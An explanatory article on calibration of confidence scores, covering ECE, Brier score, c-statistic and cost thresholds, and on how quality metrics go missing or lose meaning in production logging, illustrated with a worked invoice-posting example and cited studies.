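# How confidence scores and quality metrics lose their meaning in production

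## Confidence scores, calibration and the decisions that rest on them

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that an automated system attaches to an output as the probability that the output is right, or that some event will occur. Such systems read financial documents, estimate patients' risks and moderate online posts. Often the system acts by itself when the score is high and passes the case to a person when it is low. This works only if the score matches how often the system is right. In production, where a system handles live cases, the score can go missing from the records, or keep appearing there after it has stopped matching outcomes.

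The confidence score is one of several decision-quality indicators, which are recorded measures of how far a decision can be trusted. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard record for automated decisions, with one block of fields reserved for these indicators. The block holds an overall confidence score, a score for each component with the date of its last calibration, the fraction of expected inputs that arrived, the age of the oldest input, known data faults, a risk level and any threshold alerts. Most of these fields describe the conditions under which the system decided, but the confidence score amounts to a prediction about the decision itself, and later outcomes can prove it wrong.

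### A thousand invoices

A company might use a language model to read invoices and post the amounts to its accounts, with each entry either going straight into the ledger or waiting for a clerk. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in content moderation, where the platform accepts a model's verdict on a post if its estimated reliability reaches a threshold and otherwise escalates the post to a human moderator. In both settings, the system can act on a wrong answer or take up a person's time with a correct one.

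The company audits 1,000 entries and finds that the model gave only two different scores.

| Score | Entries | Right | Observed accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 480 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| All (mean 0.78) | 1,000 | 720 | 0.72 | 0.06 |

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The invoice model meets the condition at 0.6 but not at 0.9. A reliability diagram plots observed accuracy against score, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The invoice model's point for 0.9 lies below it, at an accuracy of 0.8. The diagram does not show how many cases each point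 represents.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. An analyst sorts the decisions into bins by score, takes the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − mean scoreₖ|

where nₖ is the number of decisions in bin k and N is the total. For the invoices this gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, which keeps only the worst gap, here 0.10.

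Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well scores rank the cases that turn out one way above those that turn out the other. It is usually measured by the c-statistic. In *Perioperative risk scores*, Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) define this for surgical patients as the probability that a randomly selected patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For yes-or-no outcomes, the c-statistic equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. Comparing right invoice entries with wrong ones, and counting ties as half, gives a c-statistic of 0.62. If the model had written 0.99 wherever it wrote 0.9, the c-statistic would still be 0.62, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but the ECE would nearly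 double to 0.114.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, coded 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A correct entry with a score of 0.9 contributes 0.01, and a wrong one contributes 0.81. At a score of 0.6, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.36. Over the 1,000 entries they add up to 198, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.198. Lower is better. The Brier score is also proper, which means that forecasters cannot improve their expected result by stating anything other than their best estimate (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*).

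Siegert sets out a split of the score into three terms that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the mean squared gap between score and observed frequency, so zero is best despite the name. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.006. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies spread around the overall rate of 0.72, which gives 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives the mean squared error, 0.198. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives this in two steps. Conditioning on the score splits the mean squared error into the variance of outcomes among cases with the same score, plus the squared gap between that score and their frequency (reliability). By the law of total variance, the first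 part equals the overall variance of outcomes (uncertainty) minus the variance of the frequencies across scores (resolution).

Because these terms can offset one another, a Brier score alone does not reveal calibration. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) makes this point for proper scoring rules generally. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) provides an example, in which a language model assigned patients' treatments to successive lines of therapy and reported its own confidence. That confidence had a Brier score of 0.195, almost the same as the invoice model's, but an ECE of 0.278, more than four times as large. A mean squared gap cannot be smaller than the square of the mean gap, so miscalibration must account for roughly 0.077 or more of the 0.195, compared with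 0.006 for the invoice model. The rest of the score was correspondingly better, so the two systems would have looked equal to anyone who checked only the Brier score.

### When acting is cheaper than asking

Suppose that a wrong entry costs the company 9, a review costs 1, and the clerk catches every error. If an entry has probability q of being right, letting it through costs (1 − q) × 9 on average, which is less than the cost of a review only when q exceeds 1 − 1/9, or about 0.889. The general threshold is 1 − (review cost / error cost), and *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that no other threshold minimises expected cost when the scores are perfectly calibrated. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces the idea to a 1970 rule of Chow's, under which a classifier abstains when the probabilities of the two answers are too close to even, given the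 cost of abstaining.

A score of 0.9 clears the threshold, so the 600 entries go through without review. If the score were right, each entry would cost an average of 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 in errors, slightly less than the 1 it costs to review. But the actual error rate is 0.2, so each costs an average of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and the company pays 1,080 for a group it could have reviewed for 600. The loss comes entirely from the score being 0.1 too high, not from the decision rule.

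The same miscalibration does no harm at other error costs. If a wrong entry cost 4 times as much as a review, the threshold would be 0.75, and both the stated 0.9 and the true 0.8 would be above it. If it cost 20 times as much, the threshold would be 0.95, and both would be below it. The miscalibration matters only when an error costs between 5 and 10 times as much as a review. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the general result that, in a choice between release and review, a wrong probability adds cost exactly when it leads to a different action from the true one, and the true probability minimises avoidable cost at every ratio of error cost to review cost. This is a fair argument against worrying about every small calibration error, but it does not help an organisation whose costs change, or one that gives the same score to several users with different costs, since each applies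 a different threshold.

Clerks also make mistakes, so the rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes r, the share of reviewed entries that stay wrong. Review is then worthwhile when q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the entry is correct, c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. If r is 5%, the invoice threshold falls to 0.839 and the 0.9 group should still go to the clerk. If r is 15%, the threshold falls to 0.739 and letting that group through is cheaper, so the overconfident score leads to the right action by luck. A single threshold can fail even within one system. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when a missed event and a false alarm have different costs, the threshold has to depend on which answer the system gave.

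An organisation that cannot put a price on its errors may set an accuracy target instead. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a threshold of 0.53 on one method's scores automated 62% of the workload at 95% accuracy. The 95% is an average over all the answers above the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, an answer that only just reaches 0.53 has a 47% chance of being wrong, and a rule that minimises expected cost would send it to review if an error cost a little more than twice as much as a review. A threshold can also miss its accuracy target on new data. Another method in the same comparison, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, achieved 94.2% on held-out data, so its error rate was 5.8%, nearly double the planned 3%.

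Confidence scores that are too low waste money on unnecessary review. In the therapy study, the model's scores led to an overestimate of the errors remaining among unreviewed patients. The estimated error rate did not fall below 5% until reviewers had checked 84% of the cohort, 21 percentage points later than the actual rate did. Reviewers spent that extra time on patients whose assignments were already correct.

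### Hard cases for the concept

Calibration by itself is a weak requirement. Suppose the invoice model gives every entry a score of 0.72. Since 72% of entries are right, calibration is perfect and the ECE is 0. However, the c-statistic is 0.5, the resolution is 0, and the Brier score is 0.2016, slightly worse than that of the miscalibrated model. With identical scores, the company has to treat every entry the same way. If an error costs 3, the threshold is 0.667 and the company automates everything, at an average cost of 0.84 per entry. With the original two scores, it would automate the 0.9 group and review the other, at an average cost of 0.76. This is a known objection to calibration measures. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) warns that always predicting the observed frequency optimises them, which is most misleading when one class dominates the data.

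Siegert constructs an example of the opposite failure. His forecasts take six values. Five are perfectly calibrated, but the sixth is 100% for events that happen 55% of the time. That one error makes the reliability term (0.034) larger than the resolution term (0.029), so always forecasting the average rate would score better.

Errors for subgroups are harder to see. Suppose that of the 400 entries with a score of 0.6, 200 come from typed invoices, of which 150 are right, and 200 come from handwritten ones, of which 90 are right. The score is calibrated for the 400 together but wrong for both halves, where the shares of correct entries are 0.75 and 0.45. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a related pattern in clinical classifiers across model families, where calibration error was substantially higher for the positive class than for the negative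 one and the aggregate ECE did not show the difference. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) use the term "strong calibration" for a score that is calibrated in every possible subgroup, and they regard it as a utopian goal. In practice somebody has to choose which subgroups to check, and they can choose only from those that were recorded.

High accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence scores. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small older image classifier, with a 110-layer network on the same set of pictures. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. These results come from 2017 image models and do not settle how current systems behave, but accuracy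 and calibration are separate properties in general. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling, a correction that rescales a model's raw outputs by one fitted number, leaves classification accuracy unchanged, so a model can give the same answers with very different confidence.

Part of the reason is how neural networks produce scores. The last step is often the softmax function, which exponentiates the raw outputs and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they obey the axioms of probability. But Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that nothing in this procedure ties the scores to observed frequencies. They tested a network that sorted 10,000 images into vehicles and animals and found that its scores were far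 too close to 0 and 1. On the correction curve they fitted, a score of 0.99 for "vehicle" corresponds to a probability of about 0.66.

### Intercept and slope

ECE measures the size of the gaps but not their direction. Medical statisticians usually want the direction, because overestimating risk leads to overtreatment and underestimating it leaves patients untreated. They fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk to get a calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which makes them too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Statisticians also estimate a calibration intercept with the slope held at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk overall. The invoice model has an intercept of −0.37 and a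 slope of 0.55, so its scores are too high on average and too extreme.

Van Calster and colleagues place these numbers in a hierarchy. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Moderate calibration, the property defined earlier, requires for example that 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Weak calibration does not guarantee moderate calibration, because the calibration curve can bend away from the diagonal even when the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Estimating the curve precisely requires many patients (one suggested minimum is 200 with the event and 200 without), so Van Calster and colleagues accept the intercept and slope alone in small datasets.

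Researchers developed a model for obstructive coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, and others tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In that test it had an AUC of 0.69, a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63. If the intercept is treated as a uniform shift, it multiplies the odds by 0.35, so a predicted risk of 50% would correspond to an actual risk of about 26%. The model overestimated risk even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck than in the original data (44% against 31%), a difference that alone would be expected to make it underestimate risk.

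In a validation on two million British patients, two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk discriminated almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. A buyer who compared only AUCs would have chosen NICE Framingham, which would select almost twice as many men for treatment.

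### Why ECE depends on bins and sample size

The invoice model's ECE was easy to calculate because the model gave only two scores. Many systems spread their scores over a continuous range, where hardly any two cases share a score, so the analyst has to group cases into bins. In a wide bin, opposite errors can cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states this defect in general form. Suppose that 300 of the 400 entries with a score of 0.6 had been right, instead of 240. A single bin for all 1,000 entries would then have a mean score of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.78, for an ECE of 0. Two bins, one for each score, would give an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

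Narrow bins avoid the cancellation but add noise, because each bin holds fewer cases. A system whose true accuracy is 90% will get 16 or fewer right out of 20 about 13% of the time, but will almost never get 480 or fewer right out of 600. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance deviations accumulate. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with samples of 200 cases in 15 bins of equal width, and ECE was systematically large. This is unsurprising, since each bin holds about 13 cases on average, and with a true accuracy of 0.8 the observed accuracy of 13 cases has a standard error of 0.11.

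With unlimited data, binned ECE can understate the true calibration error but never overstate it. Roelofs and colleagues found that in finite samples it can be too high or too low. They also found that the least biased number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases work better than bins of equal width. A fall in ECE from one month to the next may therefore reflect only a larger sample.

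The effect of bin choice on ECE varies in practice. *Rescaling Confidence* (2026) found that ECE for GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. The model's answers clustered on a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary slightly shifted many cases at once. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), by contrast, changing from 20 to as many as 50 bins altered ECE only slightly for most methods and left their ranking stable. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and having so many cases probably makes ECE less sensitive to the number of bins. A company with a few hundred audited decisions and a model that tends to give round numbers is closer to the GPT-5.2 case.

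No binning method fully removes the difficulty. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that every estimator of calibration error fails for some distribution of cases, by an amount that does not shrink as the sample grows. For a system whose scores range around 0.5, the worst-case error in estimating the squared version of ECE is at least 0.125. The failures occur where the true frequency jumps about between neighbouring scores. They propose a measure without bins, which sorts the cases by score, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus score) by that of its neighbour, and averages the products. For a calibrated system the expected average is zero, and neighbouring errors in the same direction raise it. The expected average never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and where miscalibration varies smoothly with the score,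 the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the sample size.

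## What metric erosion means and how scores go missing

Calibration checks need a score for every decision they cover, but production systems do not always record one. The term "metric erosion" comes from the Decision Event Schema, the record format introduced at the start, which Solozobov published in April 2026. A schema specifies which fields a record may contain and which are required. This one has six groups of fields, each preserving a kind of evidence that an investigator would need after a failure. Solozobov pairs each group with one way that evidence decays.

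| Field group | Evidence it preserves | Degradation type | How the evidence decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs and settings | Content staleness | Logged inputs stop matching the actual ones |
| Decision logic | Path from inputs to output | Schema drift | Recorded logic diverges from the live system |
| Decision boundary | Links between systems | Coverage erosion | Traces cover less as connections multiply |
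| Decision quality indicators | How far to trust the decision | Metric erosion | Quality measures degrade or disappear |
| Human override record | Independence of human judgment | Override accumulation | Overrides become too routine for reviewers to notice |
| Temporal metadata | Time and order of events | Ground truth delay | Outcomes arrive so late that their causes are unclear |

In Solozobov's words, metric erosion "degrades or eliminates quality metrics under operational pressure". Operational pressure means the demands of load, latency, cost, deadlines or targets that compete with measuring quality. The paper also names the harm that each field group should resist, which for the quality indicators is "calibration loss under pressure". Calibration loss describes only the cases in which a score survives, because a missing score cannot be miscalibrated. Some calibration errors also have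 nothing to do with pressure, so they are not erosion. For example, the invoice model's 0.9 may already have been too high on the day the company installed it.

This is one independent researcher's taxonomy, and the paper defines metric erosion without measuring it. It contains no count of missing scores or comparison of calibration before and after a period of heavy load. Solozobov's companion paper, *Distinguishing Governance from Compliance Evidence* (2026), derives the six properties from an analysis of past governance failures and from safety-science research on how practice drifts from written procedure.

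*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) summarises the companion paper's argument that the speed, scale and opacity of automated systems outgrow the arrangements for overseeing them, so organisations go on producing compliance paperwork while the evidence for reconstructing a decision decays. This happens in four ways: nobody captures the data, nobody can assign responsibility, nobody can reconstruct the decision logic, or outcomes reach the overseers too late. Metric erosion is not one of the four. The term seems to group failures that are separate in the underlying theory, since a missing score fits the first category and a score that nobody can yet check against outcomes fits the last.

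The schema paper offers some outside support for recording quality by citing a clinical logging format that stores the model's numerical confidence and a clinical framework that grades the documents behind a recommendation. These proposals show that other designers want such fields, but they are not evidence that the fields lose their meaning under pressure.

Many logs never had such fields. Solozobov finds no field for decision quality in CloudEvents or OpenTelemetry, two general standards for recording events in software. The decision log of Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine for applying access rules, has none either. If a company uses one of these formats unaltered, confidence scores are missing from its records because the format was designed without them, not because of erosion.

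Deliberate deletion is easier to study because testers know exactly what is missing. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the records that AI agents leave behind, starts with complete records and removes or contradicts chosen fields. It publishes both versions with a log of every change and gives each scoring method the same damaged records, so testers can check whether a method detects the damage. It does not measure how often fields vanish in production, where no such log exists.

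### Absent, uninformative or replaced

Metric erosion covers situations that need different repairs. Suppose the invoice company's model starts with calibrated scores and a clerk audits a sample of entries each week.

On busy days, a simpler program takes over some invoices and posts them with the score field empty. Missing scores are the easiest kind of erosion to find, since an analyst only has to count empty fields.

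Suppose instead that the simpler program writes 0.9 for every entry it posts. No field is empty, but the score no longer helps to tell right entries from wrong ones. Recalibration, which fits a correction from scores to observed frequencies, would help if every score were 0.1 too high. When every score is the same, it can only replace 0.9 with the group's average accuracy, which makes the score calibrated but still doesn't help to tell right entries from wrong ones.

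A company can also replace an indicator with one that is easier to produce. The weekly audit takes up a clerk's time, so the company drops it and instead reports the share of entries that the accounting software accepts without a format error. That share is available immediately and is probably close to 100%, but an invoice for 1,500 that the model posts as 150 still counts as a success. Every number on the dashboard can be correct even though none of them measures whether the amounts are right.

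Model drift differs from metric erosion because the decisions themselves get worse. If suppliers adopt a new invoice layout and accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, an audit that still runs will show the drop, so no indicator has eroded. A company that cancels its audit loses an indicator even if the model is as accurate as ever. The literature uses the term "erosion" more loosely. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, counts an unnoticed decline in model performance as erosion of the evidence that justifies the decisions. That makes sense from an auditor's point of view, since the old evidence no longer describes the current system. But it treats faults in the decisions and faults in the measurement as one problem, even though retraining the model does not restore a cancelled audit.

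Metric erosion also differs from ordinary data loss, which removes records regardless of their scores or how hard the invoices were. If a disk fails overnight and destroys an hour of records, the company has fewer cases to analyse, but those that remain still represent the whole. Under metric erosion, the pressure that removes the scores may also affect the decisions, so the surviving records can be unrepresentative. A disk that fills up only at peak load is therefore a case of metric erosion, even though an engineer would log it as a storage fault.

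### Fallbacks and defaulted inputs

The closest thing to field reports is *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, May 2026), which classifies seven ways agentic systems fail in production. Agentic systems are AI systems that work through chains of steps and calls to other software. Pandey's examples come from systems that handle around a billion events a day.

| Failure mode | What Pandey describes | What still looked healthy |
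|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | The first step picks the wrong client and later steps build on it | Each step's own checks |
| Silent tool degradation | A failing service returns cached or default values | System logs |
| Distribution collapse | A recommender narrows to repetitive content | AUC and click rate |
| Inconsistent entry points | The same request gets different answers through different channels | Each channel by itself |
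| Wrong explanation | Correct risk flags come with the wrong reason | Accuracy |
| Latency fallback | An overloaded pipeline skips inputs and uses a simpler model | Latency and error rate |
| Proxy goal | A ranking system gains clicks while user retention falls | Click rate and AUC |

These accounts all come from Pandey, also an independent researcher, who names no company and publishes no measurements from the systems. Outsiders therefore can't check the incidents or tell how common they are, but the accounts are still useful as descriptions of mechanisms.

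The latency fallback is the clearest example of operational pressure. Pandey describes a pipeline that had 100 to 150 milliseconds to retrieve data, add features, run a model and apply rules. When load slowed the early stages, a timeout sent requests to a fallback path that skipped the added features and used a simpler model. Latency stayed within target and the error rate stayed low, but the outputs became more generic and were occasionally wrong. The problem became visible only when latency spikes were compared with measures such as the acceptance rate and how often people overrode the system.

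Pandey does not say what happened to confidence scores on the fallback path. If the simpler model produces no score, the field is empty. If it does produce one, the pipeline may store it in the same field as the main model's score, although a 0.9 from one model need not mean the same as a 0.9 from the other. Calibration measured on the main path may then not apply to the fallback path. The fallback can still be reasonable, because a rough decision may serve a customer waiting for a card payment better than a late one. But the scores are hard to interpret when the record does not show which path produced each decision.

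Silent tool degradation affects the inputs. In Pandey's example, a service that supplied user profiles began to time out, and the system filled the gaps with cached or default values. The responses had the right format but lacked critical fields. Later rules treated them as complete, and incorrect approvals rose for one group of requests.

The Decision Event Schema has a field for the fraction of expected inputs present, which should expose this, but only if the pipeline counts default values as missing. Say the invoice model expects 20 inputs and an overloaded supplier database returns defaults for 5 of them. A pipeline that counts every filled field records a completeness of 1.0, while one that counts defaults as missing records 0.75. The field for the age of the oldest input has a similar problem, because a cached value looks new unless the pipeline keeps its original date.

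The score itself can be well formed in such a case. Solozobov gives a hypothetical transaction that would get a fraud risk of 0.85 from current data but gets 0.62 from stale data, below the threshold for review. No one reviews it, so its record looks the same as that of a transaction that deserved a low score. A wrongly blocked transaction usually leaves more evidence, because the customer complains or someone reviews the case. But such errors can also go unnoticed when people have no practical way to appeal, as with some automated welfare suspensions.

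In the proxy-goal example, the ranking system was supposed to surface relevant and useful content, but its operators trained and judged it on clicks and quick interactions, which were easier to measure. Clicks rose and AUC held steady while session quality and retention declined, so the click rate was still accurate but no longer tracked the goal. The decline went unnoticed for several weeks, partly because a different team owned the long-term figures.

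Pandey also tests some of the failure modes in simulations, but these add less than they appear to. In the simulation of silent tool degradation, the share of incomplete responses rises from 4% to 58% over four stages, while accuracy falls only from 0.87 to 0.84. The proposed monitor raises an alert at the second stage, when 22% of responses are incomplete and accuracy has dropped by one point. Both series are synthetic, so the result shows that the monitor reacts to incomplete responses, but not that accuracy in a real system would hold up so well as inputs go missing. Pandey also treats this simulation as support for the latency fallback, which has no simulation of its own. In the limitations section, Pandey describes all the experiments as using public benchmark datasets, which conflicts with the description of the setup.

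The cascading-error simulation gives the faulty step a low confidence, 0.31 in one version, whereas in the production account the first step chose the wrong client with high confidence. The detector looks for low-confidence steps, so it would have missed the incident as Pandey describes it. The reported scores also do not follow from the published formula, which takes the mean confidence of all the steps and subtracts half the mean confidence of the steps after the faulty one. That gives 0.762 − 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.32, but the paper reports 0.46.

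### What reduced logging leaves out

Recording quality takes time and storage, so Solozobov defines three tiers of record in the Decision Event Schema: lightweight (about 200 to 500 bytes), sampled (2 to 5 kilobytes) and full (5 to 20 kilobytes). He estimates that full records could reduce the number of decisions a tamper-evident log handles per second to between a fiftieth and a tenth of its benchmark figure, while lightweight records could reduce it to between a fifth and a half. These estimates are extrapolated from other systems' benchmarks, not from tests of the schema.

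The lightweight tier suspends all requirements for quality indicators. Ten fields are compulsory in every record:

- the schema version, the decision's identifier and its type
- the kind of logic used and the output
- whether a human overrode the decision
- the time, a sequence number and a cryptographic link to the previous record
- the tier of the record

The lowest tier requires no quality indicators, so the format designed to resist metric erosion accepts a record with no quality measures as valid. At the two higher tiers, the paper's validation rules require only one field from the quality block, the risk level. The full tier is meant to hold everything, but no rule stated in the paper would reject a full record for lacking an overall confidence score.

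The schema's compulsory tier field shows an auditor that somebody shortened the record on purpose, which is better than an unexplained gap, but it doesn't show what the missing score was. Solozobov accepts that the schema's own fields would decay like other documentation.

The choice of which decisions get a fuller record can do more damage than the number of records. One of Solozobov's suggested triggers for the sampled tier is a confidence score below a threshold, which is reasonable because people expect to investigate doubtful decisions. In the example of the 1,000 invoices, the 400 entries with a score of 0.6 would get fuller records, which keep the score, and the 600 with a score of 0.9 would get lightweight records, which omit it. The 0.6 group was calibrated, so an analyst working from the recorded scores would find an ECE of 0. The true ECE was 0.06, and all of it came from the 0.9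 group, whose entries went into the ledger without review. A random sample of all decisions would avoid this bias and use the same amount of storage, but it would include fewer of the doubtful cases.

Scores can also go missing when they are added after the decision. The schema allows some quality fields to be filled in later, in a separate record that refers back to the original, so that the original stays sealed. If the process that adds them fails or falls behind, the original remains valid without the quality evidence. This is likely under heavy load, because the process competes with live decisions for the same resources.

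### Rules that are always certain

Many production systems combine a model with fixed rules, such as posting any invoice under 50 from a known supplier. Solozobov compares types of system and rates rule engines as able to supply quality indicators by construction, because their outputs are "exact pass/fail". Machine-learning models get a lower rating because their confidence scores are "uncalibrated by default".

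A rule's exact score shows only that the rule applied, and the resulting decision may still be wrong. Suppose the rule layer assigns a confidence of 1.0 to every entry it posts, and 90% of those entries are right. The model handles the rest with 85% accuracy and calibrated scores. If rules post 300 of 1,000 entries, mean confidence is 0.895 and accuracy is 0.865. If they post 600, mean confidence rises to 0.94 but accuracy rises only to 0.88. The gap doubles from 3 points to 6, although neither the model nor the rules have changed.

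Solozobov does say the ratings measure what evidence an architecture produces, not whether it is adequate. On that reading, the high mark for rules is defensible, but a constant 1.0 should not go into a confidence field. An empty field with a note that a rule made the decision would be more accurate and would keep the constant out of the average.

### When the model interface returns no probabilities

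A company that uses a language model through a provider's interface can record only what the interface returns. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for each candidate token. Some interfaces return the logarithm of the chosen token's probability, called a logprob. If the model labels an invoice "approved" and the logprob of that token is −0.105, the token's probability is about 0.90. The company can use this probability as a confidence score.

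Developers report that logprobs are sometimes unavailable. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who relied on logprobs for classification reports that both models returned them reliably until the user switched on Structured Outputs, a setting that forces answers into a fixed format. The models then returned an empty list. According to an error message quoted in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models", meaning models that work through intermediate steps before answering. But one post in that thread says GPT-5.1 did return some logprobs, and a later one reports that the original problem could not be reproduced. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin asked about a rejected request and learned that Gemini did not yet support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible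 interface. The answer concerned only that interface.

These are individual posts about particular models and settings, and providers change their interfaces often, so the posts do not establish what any provider supports today. OpenAI lists "none" among six reasoning settings for the newer GPT-5.6, so a developer can still switch reasoning off, but that alone does not guarantee logprobs. A company has to test the exact combination of model, setting and interface it uses, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

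Unlike an error message, which stops the request, an empty list of logprobs can pass unnoticed and turn into a false score. Pipelines commonly calculate the probability of a whole answer by adding up the logprobs of its tokens and taking the exponential. The sum of an empty list is 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1. If somebody switched on an output format setting that caused the list to come back empty, a pipeline that didn't check for this would record a confidence of 1.0 for every answer.

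Without logprobs, a developer can fill the confidence field again by asking the model to state its confidence, but this is a different measure. Stated confidence was badly calibrated in the therapy study, though token probabilities are not necessarily better, so the new scores may be no worse than the old ones. Even so, a threshold that the company set on the old scores has no established meaning for the new ones, and a chart that joins the two series would hide the change in measure.

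The same difficulty grows when one AI agent delegates work to agents from outside vendors. Solozobov points out that the coordinating system cannot force vendors to disclose how well calibrated their commercial models are. He proposes requiring agents to report their own confidence in a dedicated field, but adds that these reports need an outside check, such as calibration data that an auditor can inspect. Without such a check, the field records only what the agent output.

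### How missing scores flatter the dashboard

Suppose that a system's scored decisions are right 95% of the time and that its fallback decisions, which carry no score, are right 80% of the time. The dashboard covers only scored decisions. As load grows, more traffic takes the fallback path. For every 1,000 decisions the results are:

| Fallback share | Errors among scored decisions | Errors among fallback decisions | True accuracy | Dashboard |
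|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 95% |
| 10% | 45 | 20 | 93.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 40 | 40 | 92.0% | 95% |
| 40% | 30 | 80 | 89.0% | 95% |

Between the second row and the last, true accuracy falls from 93.5% to 89% and errors rise from 65 to 110, but the accuracy shown on the dashboard does not change. An alert set to fire below 93% would not fire, even though true accuracy falls below that level once the fallback share exceeds about 13%. If the scored decisions all have a score of 0.95, their ECE is 0 throughout.

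The size of the error is the fallback share multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the two groups:

dashboard accuracy − true accuracy = f × (a_scored − a_fallback)

With a fallback share of 40%, the bias is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. Missing scores would cause no bias if the two paths were equally accurate or if the scores went missing at random. A high share of missing scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of harm.

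If the dashboard also showed the fallback share, readers could see how little the 95% establishes about overall accuracy. If 10% of decisions are unscored and nothing is known about them, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%. If 40% are unscored, the range is 57% to 97%. Checking the outcomes of a random sample of fallback decisions would narrow the range considerably. In the 40% case, a sample of 100 would estimate their accuracy with a standard error of about 4 points, which contributes only about 1.6 points to the error of the overall figure.

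The overall figure would still not be enough to decide what to review. With the invoice company's costs of 9 for an error and 1 for a review, the threshold for release is 88.9%. At a fallback share of 40%, the true average is 89%, just above that threshold, so a manager who knew only the average might release everything. But the fallback decisions are right only 80% of the time. Releasing 400 of them would cost 720 in errors, while reviewing them would cost 400.

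Some pipelines carry forward a typical score instead of leaving the field empty. If each fallback decision received a score of 0.95, the 40% case would have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.89, for an ECE of 0.06. An audit of outcomes across all decisions could detect this miscalibration, but nobody could find the affected decisions by looking for empty fields.

The example so far assumes that the fallback path takes a representative sample of the work. In practice, slow cases are more likely to hit a time limit, and they may also be the hard ones. Suppose 70% of invoices are simple and 30% are complex, and the main model is right on 98% of the simple ones and 88% of the complex ones, again 95% overall. The fallback program is right on 70% of complex invoices. If load pushes a third of the complex invoices onto the fallback path, the dashboard rises to 95.8% while true accuracy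 falls to 93.2%. If all of them go there, the dashboard shows 98% and true accuracy is 89.6%.

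## How calibration is lost when the world or the pipeline changes

A log can be misleading even if it records the model's actual score for every decision. A deployed model is usually fixed, so it gives the same inputs the same score from year to year. But how often predictions scored 0.8 are correct depends on which cases get that score and what happens to them afterwards, and both can change even if the model doesn't.

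### Three kinds of shift

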